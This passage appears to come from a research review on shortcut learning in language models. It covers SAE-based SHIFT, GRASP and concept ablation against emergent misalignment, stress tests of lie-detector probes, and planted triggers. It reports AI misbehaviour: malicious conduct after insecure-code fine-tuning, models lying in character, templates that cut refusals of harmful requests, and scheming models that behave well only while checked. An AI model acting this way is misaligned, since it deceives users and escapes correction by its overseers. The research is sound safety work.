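| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% (89.0%) | 95.0% (92.9%) |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0% (91.9%) | 95.0% (93.1%) |

The original Pythia probe matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time. These two figures reveal what it did in the held-out cells, female professors and male nurses. Let *p* be its accuracy on the two groups it trained on and *q* its accuracy on profession in the held-out cells. A wrong answer about profession in a held-out cell is always a match for gender, so

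(*p* + *q*)/2 = 0.619 and (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2 = 0.874

which gives *p* = 99.3% and *q* = 24.5%. The probe followed gender about three-quarters of the time when the two features disagreed. After SHIFT and retraining, the same calculation gives *q* = 91%.

The retrained Pythia probe matched gender only 52% of the time, where 50% means no reliance on gender. Retraining could easily have undone the repair, because the biographies were still fully confounded and any trace of gender left in the activations would have helped the new probe fit them. Gemma needed the retraining more, since only three of its influential latents were kept after the judging and its accuracy on profession stayed at 76% until the new probe learned to use what remained.

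Marks and colleagues also tried the method with individual neurons in place of latents, but could interpret almost none of them and gave up. They then made the test easier for neurons by using balanced data to choose the 55 that contributed most to the probe's reliance on gender. Ablating these raised Pythia's accuracy to only 75.5%, because they carried information about profession as well as gender.

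Concept bottleneck probing also needs no counterexamples. Its probe's only inputs are measures of how close the model's representation of a text is to each concept in a list. It reached 83.3% on Pythia and 90.2% on Gemma. SHIFT did better on Pythia, but did better on Gemma only after the researchers retrained the probe.

### Deleting the gendered words

In 2025, other researchers repeated the Pythia experiment and questioned how much it shows. Ten of the 55 ablated latents belonged to an SAE placed just after the embedding layer, which gives each token a fixed vector regardless of context, so those latents can respond only to particular tokens, such as "she".

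| Change | Accuracy on profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablate only the 10 at the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words and train a new probe | 93.7% | 89.2% |

For the last row, the researchers used no SAE. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the result. It did as well as SHIFT with retraining. With a different language model, a probe trained only on the embeddings, averaged over the text, reached 92.7%. The task therefore needs hardly any of the context-dependent information that a language model computes. Knowing which words appear in a biography is nearly enough to tell a nurse from a professor, and a short list of words is enough to identify the person's gender.

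The comparison slightly favors word deletion. The 93.7% comes from a probe on the model's first layer, while SHIFT used the fourth. On the fourth layer, deletion gave 86.5%. Without balanced test data, a trainer would have had no direct way to know that the first layer was better.

Marks agreed with the main criticism in an online reply, and distinguished between testing whether the method works as intended and testing whether it beats simpler ones. On the first question, the ablations might have left enough information about gender for the retrained probe to pick it up again, but the experiment showed that this did not happen. The method does not beat simpler ones on these biographies.

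Marks considers it shaky to argue that word deletion will obviously fail on subtler shortcuts while SHIFT has no reason to. If SHIFT succeeded here only because ablating latents amounted to deleting words, it may fail wherever word deletion fails. Ablating only the 45 later latents still raised accuracy from about 62% to 84%, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the worst group remained far behind. Marks concludes that only tests on harder tasks can settle the question.

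We therefore learn more from the replication about the dataset than about SHIFT. A good score on these biographies is weak evidence that a method could remove a shortcut such as flattery, which no list of words can capture, but it is not evidence that the method would fail. Marks doubts that SAEs can discover a shortcut, and meant the experiment to show instead that a trainer who already knows about one can remove it without labelled data that isolate it. Word deletion does this too, but only when the trainer can say which words carry the shortcut.

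### Turning shortcut removal into a score

Anyone who wants to compare many SAEs cannot ask a person to inspect latents for each. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure and used it to score the SAEs themselves. They trained a probe on confounded biographies or product reviews, ablated the latents that seemed to carry the unwanted feature, and measured accuracy on balanced data. The score is

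*S* = (*A*ₐ − *A*₀) / (*A*\* − *A*₀)

where *A*₀ is the probe's accuracy before ablation, *A*ₐ its accuracy afterwards and *A*\* the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended feature. SHIFT's result on Pythia before retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

In the fastest version, researchers train a second probe to predict the unwanted feature and ablate the latents that contribute most to its predictions. A latent's contribution is (*w* · *v*)(*f*₊ − *f*₋), where *w* holds the second probe's weights and *f*₊ and *f*₋ are the latent's average activities on texts with and without the feature. This requires labels for the unwanted feature. The trainer in the original problem has no usable ones, because they coincide with the labels for the intended feature. The fast version tests how cleanly an SAE separates two known features and leaves out the task of recognising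 the unwanted one.

The choice of SAE matters a good deal. A single Top-K SAE raised Pythia's accuracy to 90%, compared with 88% for standard SAEs throughout the model in the original experiment. A standard SAE at the embedding layer alone already gave 86%.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) then used the score as one of eight measures for comparing more than 200 SAEs, usually with 20 latents ablated. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time, did best on Gemma-2-2B. Most other designs did worse as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. The researchers suspect that large SAEs split a concept such as gender into many narrow latents, so ablating 20 of them removes less of it. Matryoshka's advantage disappeared on the smaller Pythia-160M, which may represent concepts such as professions less well.

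More recent work casts doubt on the score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had also worked on SAEBench, checked whether better SAEs score higher. Nobody knows what a perfect SAE for a real language model would look like, so Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions and compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one that contained the true directions.

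| Latents ablated | Rank correlation between removal score and match to the true directions |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents ablated, SAEs that matched the true directions better tended to score worse. Even with 10 ablated, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and the correlation between score and match to the true directions ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial model. On Gemma-2-2B, the score at 500 latents fell as SAEs trained for longer, and at 10 it fell for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that the score rose on average during training, but they trained for 200 million tokens, compared with Chanin's 1.5 billion.

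Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score. The formula counts any ablation that makes the probe more accurate as a success, whatever the ablated latents represent. That is a serious flaw in a measure of SAE quality. It matters less to someone training a classifier only for accuracy, but they have no balanced data to measure the improvement.

### Keeping a concept out of fine-tuning

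SHIFT repairs only a probe, but fine-tuning can teach the language model itself a shortcut. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning. This makes it harder for the model to learn to use the unwanted concept. The directions come either from SAE latents or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

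They applied it to emergent misalignment, the wider malicious behaviour that fine-tuning on insecure code can cause. This is also a confounding problem. The flaws in the usual training set's code are hidden, as a malicious programmer would hide them, so every example teaches the model both how to write such code and how to behave like the sort of person who would write it. When researchers presented the same code as teaching material, the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

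According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), concept ablation reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model also needed a new set of SAEs and people to interpret their latents. The paper recommends stopping training early, which needs no access to the model's internals.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to do without the interpretation. They also object to deleting a concept from the activations, because the model may need it for legitimate purposes. Their method, GRASP, leaves the concept in place and stops fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it.

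GRASP fine-tunes the model twice. The first run is ordinary, and the researchers keep only the changes it made to each weight matrix. Such a matrix of changes is a sum of simple patterns, each of which reads one direction *v* in the layer's input and writes one direction *u* in its output. The researchers find the strongest pattern, *uv*ᵀ, and start again from the original model. In the second run, they remove that pattern from every training update *g*:

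*g* → *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ *uv*ᵀ

Here ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern the update contains.

The strongest pattern should be the unwanted one if the unwanted behaviour is uniform and the task is varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each example pushes the weights by 3 units towards a malicious persona, always through the same pattern. Suppose also that learning to write insecure code has a total strength of 1 unit, spread evenly over 25 patterns for different kinds of flaw, so each has a strength of 1/√25 = 0.2. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the overlap between the strongest pattern and the persona is at least 1 − 2 × 0.2/3, or 0.87, minus an error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Removing the strongest pattern would reduce the task's strength by at most about a fifth.

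They set GRASP beside published results for concept ablation on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Writing insecure code counts as the task here, so a higher figure in the last column is better:

| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on new coding problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation with an SAE | 2.4% | 87.3% |
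| Concept ablation with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Concept ablation had a much smaller effect with SAEs than with principal components, so the tenfold reduction is not evidence for SAEs in particular.

In a second experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on subtly bad medical advice. GRASP lowered the share of misaligned answers on other subjects from 2.7% to 0.5%, without changing how closely the model followed the training style on medical questions. Ablating a direction derived from the same pattern at inference lowered the share to 0.3%, but the model then refused 65 of 800 questions and largely lost the medical style.

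The third experiment used real posts from financial forums on Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on topics such as immigration from 0.336 to 0.473, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it to 0.397. Both made the model's financial advice worse, with its score for substance falling from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.99 with GRASP and 0.77 without it.

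None of these experiments resembles the problem of Spanish code and English prose. In that problem, the intended feature is as uniform as the shortcut, because every example involves the same distinction between code and prose. This breaks the assumption that the task is varied, so the strongest pattern could be language, code or a mixture of the two. If it is code, removing it would strengthen the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues accept that their guarantee doesn't hold when the assumptions fail, and they suggest looking for a clear gap between the strongest pattern and the next one. But a gap would show only that one pattern dominates, not that it is the unwanted one.

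### Editing the weights of reasoning models

The experiments so far concern classifiers or fine-tuning. A finished model can also be sensitive to irrelevant details, especially a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this sensitivity by editing the weights, with no further training.

They begin with mathematics problems and add a condition that has no bearing on the answer. For each model they collect up to 20 pairs in which it solves the original problem but fails the altered one. They then find two directions in the activations:

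- **A local direction.** The researchers feed the model the same chain of reasoning after each version of the problem, and compare its activations at the points where the extra condition most changes its prediction of the next word.
- **A global direction.** They let the model reason freely about each version and compare its average activations over the two chains.

Next, they identify the neurons and attention heads that push activations along these directions, and edit the output weights. For a direction *d* of length 1, an output weight vector *w* becomes

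*w*′ = *w* − (*d* · *w*)*d*

If *d* = (1, 0) and *w* = (3, 4), the new vector is (0, 4). The edited neuron can no longer write along *d* on any input, but the rest of its output stays the same.

Across five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 53.7% to 65.5% on the altered problems and from 65.2% to 67.2% on the original ones. The pairs all came from one benchmark, so the directions carried over to problems from other benchmarks, though only for distracting conditions in mathematics.

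Fu and colleagues also checked whether the edits changed the reasoning as they intended. After the local edit alone, a language model compared the chains and judged that 51.6% relied less on the irrelevant condition and 4.4% relied on it more. The share of answers that repeated the condition's wording fell by 77.5%. The edited models also wrote shorter answers, but brevity does not explain the whole gain, because four methods that shortened answers more reached at most 62.7% on the altered problems.

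SWEET requires pairs of examples that vary an irrelevant detail while the correct answer stays the same. A trainer with only Spanish code and English prose has no such pairs, so SWEET does not solve the problem of fully confounded data. But it may need only a few pairs. A trainer who could translate the comments and variable names in 20 Spanish programs into English might apply the same idea, though adding the translated programs to the training data could also work.

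### Who decides what is unwanted

Each method relies on a judgement or an assumption about which feature the trainer wants. In SHIFT, people make that judgement by inspecting the latents. Karvonen and colleagues tried to replace these people with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model rated from 0 to 4 how closely each latent related to gender and to each profession, based on five texts that strongly activated the latent and the words the latent promoted.

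The researchers refined the instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples. Agreement between the judge and the human labels then reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge often missed a connection, so they counted even a rating of 1 as related. It still made many mistakes, although gender and profession are among the easiest concepts to recognise. These mistakes had little effect on the comparison of SAEs, since scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81, but a developer repairing a single classifier cannot average over errors in this way.

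Some latents have no correct label because they respond to a mixture of features. For example, a latent that responds to Spanish variable names carries information about both language and code. If one of these is the intended feature and the other is the shortcut, a judge must either keep the latent and leave some of the shortcut in place, or ablate it and remove some of the intended feature. In Mueller and colleagues' steering experiments, changing one latent usually altered several features, which suggests that such mixtures are common.

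Deciding which latents to ablate is hardest where SHIFT would be most valuable. Marks gives the example of a model that might tell people either what it thinks is correct or what they think is correct. Latents for the two could be active on much the same texts, so someone reading those texts may be unable to tell which latent to ablate. GRASP avoids reading latents, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues still advise users to inspect the strongest pattern and use their knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it.

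A trainer also can't use the training data to detect a wrong decision about which latents to ablate. When Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-2-2B, the probes relied on profession more than gender, the reverse of what Marks and colleagues had found with the same model and two professions. To get a useful score, Karvonen and colleagues therefore treated profession as the unwanted feature. Ablation lowered the probe's accuracy on profession from 86% to 65% and raised its accuracy on gender from 64% to 83%. The procedure works equally well for removing either feature. A trainer who wanted a profession classifier but ablated the wrong latents could end up with a gender classifier, and after retraining it could still label every male professor and female nurse in the training set correctly.

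## How far results from toy setups carry

Other researchers matched SHIFT by deleting pronouns and titles. This made SHIFT look less impressive, because results on such an easy task are weak evidence of how a method will do on harder ones. Experiments with confounded training data can mislead in similar ways, since the researchers may have made mistakes, their scores may not measure what the names suggest, or the results may not hold for models trained on natural data.

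### Are the experiments sound?

The person who designed the feature-strength experiments puts the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The write-up describes the project as slightly less rigorous than a mid-programme progress report at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

AI tools wrote much of the code, and they often misread their instructions. The designer checked the work by reading the tools' reports for sensible designs and baselines, running an automated reviewer, and spot-checking that the released code reproduced the main figures. These checks do not replace a detailed code review, because code with a bug can reproduce the same wrong figure.

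The designer worries most about the passages. A person looked at only some of them, and the two language models that wrote and checked them both come from Anthropic, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of the Spanish passages labelled X contain no lie because the checking model mistook accurate passages for lies. The rule "X means lying" then fails on those passages, but "X means Spanish" always holds, so training will favour the language. Such mistakes are most likely for features that are hard to judge, such as lying and harmful advice, so they could make the safety features look weaker than they are. Agreement between models would not rule out this problem, because a flaw in the passages affects every model trained on them.

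The write-up is also inconsistent in places. According to the introduction to its robustness checks, the comparison across models used the earlier set of 21 features, but the results a few lines later are for 37 features and 100 pairs. This matters because the later additions include the triggers and safety features on which probing and fine-tuning disagree most. The figure of 37 is probably right, since a related check on three of the same models is also described as using 100 pairs covering all 37 features. The main text refers to six other models, but the appendix lists only five. The city feature is described once as a choice between two cities and once as the presence or absence of one.

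None of these slips changes a headline figure. Lovering and colleagues, and Hermann and Lampinen, used quite different data and found the same broad pattern, in which models tend to follow whichever feature they can pick up more easily. The low rank of the safety features has less support. To test it, the researchers could repeat the contests with new passages for those features, written by people or by a model from another company.

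### What a strength measures

The study treats every feature as either present or absent, but the thresholds for being present differ widely. A passage counts as lying if it contains at least one clearly false claim, as figurative if it has several metaphors or similes, and as capitals only if every letter is a capital. Comparing lying with capitals can therefore mean comparing one false sentence with a change to the whole text. False claims and capital letters have no natural common scale, so the ranking depends on the definitions as well as the features.

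The researchers best answer this objection with tests that intensified the losing feature, for instance by making every sentence a lie. Large gaps in strength remained, so the amount of lying in a passage cannot explain most of lying's weakness as a feature. But these tests left the winning feature at full strength. Capitalising a single sentence would give a fairer comparison with a single lie.

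Detecting false claims also requires factual knowledge, whereas detecting capitals only requires distinguishing them from lowercase letters. Part of the gap between the two features may therefore reflect facts that a small model hasn't learned.

It is also unclear what should count as one feature. The study treats being in Spanish as a single feature, though it involves vocabulary, spelling and grammar, but treats jargon and acronyms as separate features. Dates are a feature of their own and also fall under the study's definition of dense numbers. Splitting Spanish into several features might have made each one weaker, and combining lying, harmful advice and sycophancy might have produced a stronger one.

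### Choosing pairs that matter for safety

The paper that reports matching SHIFT by deleting words also argues that the field has worked on how well its methods separate features but thought too little about which features need separating. Earlier tests separated gender from profession, the sentiment of a review from the type of product, and Tokyo from the property of being a city in Asia. For safety, the paper favors tests that separate doing what people want from doing what looks good to them.

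They suggest using SHIFT to improve a deception probe or make a reward model less sycophantic, and comparing the results with those of simpler methods. When they wrote, they knew of no work that had separated safety-relevant features this way.

Simple pairs do have the advantage that their held-out cells are easy to label, since anyone can recognise Spanish prose. Separating what people want from what looks good is harder, because the experimenter needs replies that look good but aren't what people want, and someone who can recognise them. One way to get such replies is to hide information from the judges, for example by collecting programs that pass the tests a judge sees but fail others that only the experimenter has. This takes more work than translating a passage, but it would bring the held-out cells much closer to the cases that worry developers.

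The feature-strength study falls between toy and realistic setups. It includes lying, sycophancy and harmful advice, but mostly pairs them with stylistic features such as leetspeak. A developer is more likely to confuse lying with disobedience than with a style of writing.

### Perfect and imperfect correlations

In natural data, shortcuts usually have exceptions. The feature-strength researchers list such imperfect correlations among what they would like to study next. The theory in the essay on tie training assumes "imperfect correlations", meaning that no combination of spurious features perfectly matches any combination of the intended ones, so it does not cover a fully confounded set.

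A model may learn less from exceptions that occur naturally in its training data than from counterexamples designed by an experimenter. In the feature-strength experiments, the result depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the training set. If that held everywhere, models trained on large natural datasets would rarely learn shortcuts, since even a 99.9% correlation leaves 1,000 exceptions in a million examples. But BERT learned the word-overlap rule even though MNLI contains pairs that contradict it. A model could fit many of those pairs by adding a crude rule about negation, without giving up the word-overlap rule.

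A model can also learn a shortcut from a small number of examples. Researchers at NC State (2025) studied shortcuts that are hard to detect because their signal is weaker than that of the intended feature. They found that these shortcuts could still do severe damage, and that models learned them mainly from a handful of the samples containing them, so they proposed removing those samples from the training data. Fully confounded experiments leave out this case, in which only a few examples do the damage.

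### Lie detectors that follow compliance

It is easiest to check whether the toy results predict real failures where people already train classifiers for a safety feature. Researchers have built many probes to detect when a language model is lying, and the honest and dishonest training examples usually differ in more than honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight of these probes and a version of one that they adapted to chat.

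Researchers asked three language models questions while the models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and asked the same questions again while the models acted as ordinary assistants. A person reviewed the resulting 8,916 answers. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A user who believes such an answer is equally misinformed even if, as some people would say, role-play isn't lying.

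In the simplest test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. This confounds lying with the prompt, because every lie follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

Another test uses answers that are either true or compliant with an instruction, but not both. For example, the model is asked to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. If a probe's training data contained only true answers that follow the instruction and false answers that break it, these are the two combinations held out for testing.

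The scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B. Each is the chance that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
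| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' own training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 when truth and compliance disagreed. The other scored 0.956, but its direction seems to be reversed in general, since it scored only 0.196 in the simplest test.

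To break the correlation between truth and compliance, the researchers trained their own probe on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt requires a wrong answer. The probe's perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 after the character prompts is more impressive, because the training data included no such characters.

The probe may still rely on other shortcuts. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly against compliance and two other suspected shortcuts, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed a character prompt. It must have been relying on something the researchers had not identified. The tests also cover only models with at most 70 billion parameters and single questions, whereas the researchers note that real chatbots often drift into a character over a long conversation.

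The toy experiments predict this kind of failure. Lying is a weak feature, so a probe trained on confounded examples of it will probably detect something else. But no one could have predicted from the feature strengths that the probe would detect compliance, because compliance was not among the 37 features.

### Sentence patterns that stand in for subject matter

Few teams have looked for the same shortcut in both planted and natural data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) does so for syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. In its opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same template.

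To plant the shortcut, they took facts from Wikipedia and wrote each kind of fact in its own template. Facts about which country a place is in had one sequence of parts of speech, and facts about a work's genre had another. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 such examples, then tested how often the models completed a fact correctly:

| Model | Usual template | Usual template, key words replaced by opposites | Template from another subject |
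|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

The models still gave the trained answer when the sentence was changed to mean the opposite, but they often failed when the sentence used a template from another subject. Larger models did no better. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when random words filled the template, so the template alone was not enough.

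For natural data, Shaib and colleagues used part of a public collection of instructions that OLMo 2 had trained on. When judging the sentiment of short messages, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 85% with reworded versions of templates that suited the task and 48% with those that did not. Its score fell less on an inference task, from 61% to 46%. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36% on sentiment, but the researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on the same data.

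The natural test also has a design weakness, because the researchers did not know which templates a model had seen with which inputs. They counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a near-copy of it, so this sorting produces some drop in accuracy even if the model uses no shortcut. The planted experiment gives much stronger evidence because the researchers knew which templates belonged to which subject.

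The researchers also tested whether templates can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. OLMo 2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when each was preceded by an instruction from a set of reasoning tasks. Those tasks contain no refusals, so the model may have learned that text in this form calls for an answer. But an instruction from mathematics tasks raised refusals to 48%, so an unfamiliar template does not always reduce them.

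### Cues planted in ordinary training data

Between the toy setups and natural data are experiments that plant a cue in otherwise ordinary examples. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, put a misleading pattern into either 10% or 90% of the training data. They trained three Llama models on nine such datasets by three methods, which gave 162 models in all. The methods were fine-tuning on example replies, DPO, and KTO, another method that learns from preferences. The table gives average accuracy with the pattern in 10% and then 90% of the data:

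| Task and planted pattern | Example replies | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, where the preferred reply is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Questions about a text, where the answer is never near the start | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a text, where correct replies contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
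| Arithmetic, where correct solutions contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic, where every answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

Only some patterns lowered accuracy much, and accuracy sometimes rose. These results don't establish that planted shortcuts matter less in realistic training than in toy classifiers, because accuracy is a poor measure of reliance here. A model that has learned to add a date to every reply can still answer correctly, and the researchers did not test it on questions where a reply with a date had to be wrong. Even where accuracy barely changed, the models may still have relied on the pattern.

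The damage that did occur is also hard to attribute to a shortcut, because any model trained mostly on "no answer" learns to give that reply. The gaps between the methods are already large at 10%, so they may reflect how well each method teaches the task more than how it handles the pattern. These results are compatible with the earlier finding that DPO and fine-tuning follow the same features, because the two studies measured different things.

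A single token can have a much larger effect, as the date token in *LoRA Users Beware* did. The paper also varied how many training examples of a class contained the token. With one token in half of them, the smallest model already did much better on test texts that contained the token than on clean ones. The gap widened when fine-tuning could change more of the model. When the inserted tokens made up a tenth of each affected text, letting fine-tuning change more of the model generally narrowed the gap instead.

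The five models tested ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and the texts included film reviews and biographies. The results support the finding that fine-tuned models favour triggers, this time in other models and in texts written by people. Standard grammar correction and paraphrasing did not reliably remove the triggers, sometimes because the tools kept a planted date or name as part of the meaning. Leftover markup in a real dataset could therefore survive the usual cleaning.

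### Test models that may be too easy to read

Researchers often test interpretability tools on models they fine-tuned to have an odd property. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that signs of this fine-tuning can be detected even when the models process unrelated text. They studied 33 models, including some trained on false facts about baking and others on risky financial advice.

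Researchers ran each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in its activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated the average change into words and added it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. The baking model's change translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it made the model write about baking when asked for a joke.

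An AI investigator with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models, using at most five questions. The best investigator without it did so in 39%, with 50 questions. A tool that looks powerful on these models may only be detecting an unusually strong trace of the fine-tuning.

The trace seems to come from overfitting to a theme that all the training examples share. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Mixing in unrelated text also weakened the trace, even at one unrelated sample for every ten training samples. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the investigators' average grade was no higher than the level for naming the general topic. However, mixing in unrelated text also made some models learn the intended false facts less well.

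A confounded classifier also trains on a narrow set of passages, so the same method might show that the passages involved Spanish and code, but it would not show which of the two the classifier relies on. The warning applies more strongly to models with a single planted behaviour, because the subject of their training data largely reveals the behaviour. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training set of such a model, while checking that the model still learns the behaviour.

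### Results that change between checkpoints

Most of these experiments start from one finished language model. Wen, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that the choice of starting point can change the result. They examined checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining.

One test is a prompt with worked sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. After "192 − 189 = 3", a model that continues the pattern will answer "68 − 60" with 4, while one that calculates will answer 8. OLMo 3 32B answered correctly 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% of the time after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% of the time after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks were steady throughout pretraining.

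Training for one more step hardly changed the model's answers, so the swings were not just noise between steps. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of pretraining determine which prevails.

Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more inclined to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less inclined. A claim that a kind of training data causes misbehaviour may therefore hold for one checkpoint but not for a neighbouring one.

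This does not necessarily undermine feature strengths. The high agreement between different models suggests that large gaps in strength are fairly stable, and Wen and colleagues did not run contests of this kind. Near ties are less certain, because retraining alone can change the winner. OLMo's developers publish its intermediate checkpoints, so researchers could repeat the contests on several neighbouring checkpoints to see whether the ranking changes.

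The same work also provides some of the best evidence that small tests can predict broader behavior. The researchers chose one checkpoint that did well on their tests and a later one that did badly, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions and the second 29.8%. After general training, the first resisted 53% of attacks in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful reply for the model, compared with 21% for the second. The researchers hand-picked these two checkpoints, although the first also beat others they sampled nearby. Across checkpoints, performance on one dataset correlated only weakly with performance on another. The correlation was 0.43 even between two collections of film reviews, though correlations were higher in larger models.

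### From classifiers to models that act

A classifier gives one answer about one passage, while a model that acts may write code, run it and respond to the result, so each choice affects what it sees next. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* connects the two cases with what it calls a "wrong-but-useful" model, in which an AI scores each action on a list of features and chooses based on the total. In this model, a shortcut is a feature with more weight than it should have. For example, apparent success may count for more than real success.

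The research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* starts from behaviour instead. It is about which of several policies (ways of choosing actions) a model tends to learn when all of them do about equally well in training. It calls these tendencies "generalization propensities". A researcher measures one by training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, and testing it for a broader trait, such as malice in ordinary conversation. By this definition, training on Spanish code and English prose and then testing on Spanish prose and English code is a very small propensity test.

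The agenda gives two reasons for studying these tendencies. First, developers can never train a model on every situation it will meet. Second, they may be unable to train out some kinds of misbehaviour based on what the model does, because a model that is hiding its aims (scheming) can behave well while anyone is checking. It would then help if models tended to learn the honest policy in the first place. *Learning Theory*, an agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly aims to turn the factors that shape learning into ways of controlling it.

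A reader of the first agenda objected that research on inductive bias usually concerns tendencies far simpler than scheming. A model's preference for Spanish over code may reveal nothing about its preference for one long-term aim over another. The agenda's author agreed that these tendencies differ in complexity, and wants to study the complex ones directly while borrowing ideas from simpler cases. One such idea is that a model learns a policy more easily if it already has much of the machinery the policy requires. Lovering and colleagues found a similar effect for grammar, but nobody has shown that it holds for aims.

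Models that act may also learn traits in groups. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as collections of correlated propensities and suggests that they may predict how a model behaves in new situations. Emergent misalignment after training on insecure code fits this idea. If training strengthens a whole persona at once, lying, harmful advice and sycophancy could each have low strength when measured separately, while the persona that combines them is easy to learn. Results were hard to predict even with six features, which is a reason to expect such surprises.

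In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions determine much of its training data, whereas in the classifier experiments the trainer decides which cells to leave empty. A model that learns by trial and error might reach an empty cell by accident and be corrected, or it might settle on a shortcut early and never try the actions that would expose it. Strengths measured on fixed passages cannot predict which will happen. The feature-strength researchers suggest future experiments on both reinforcement learning and shortcuts in models that take actions.
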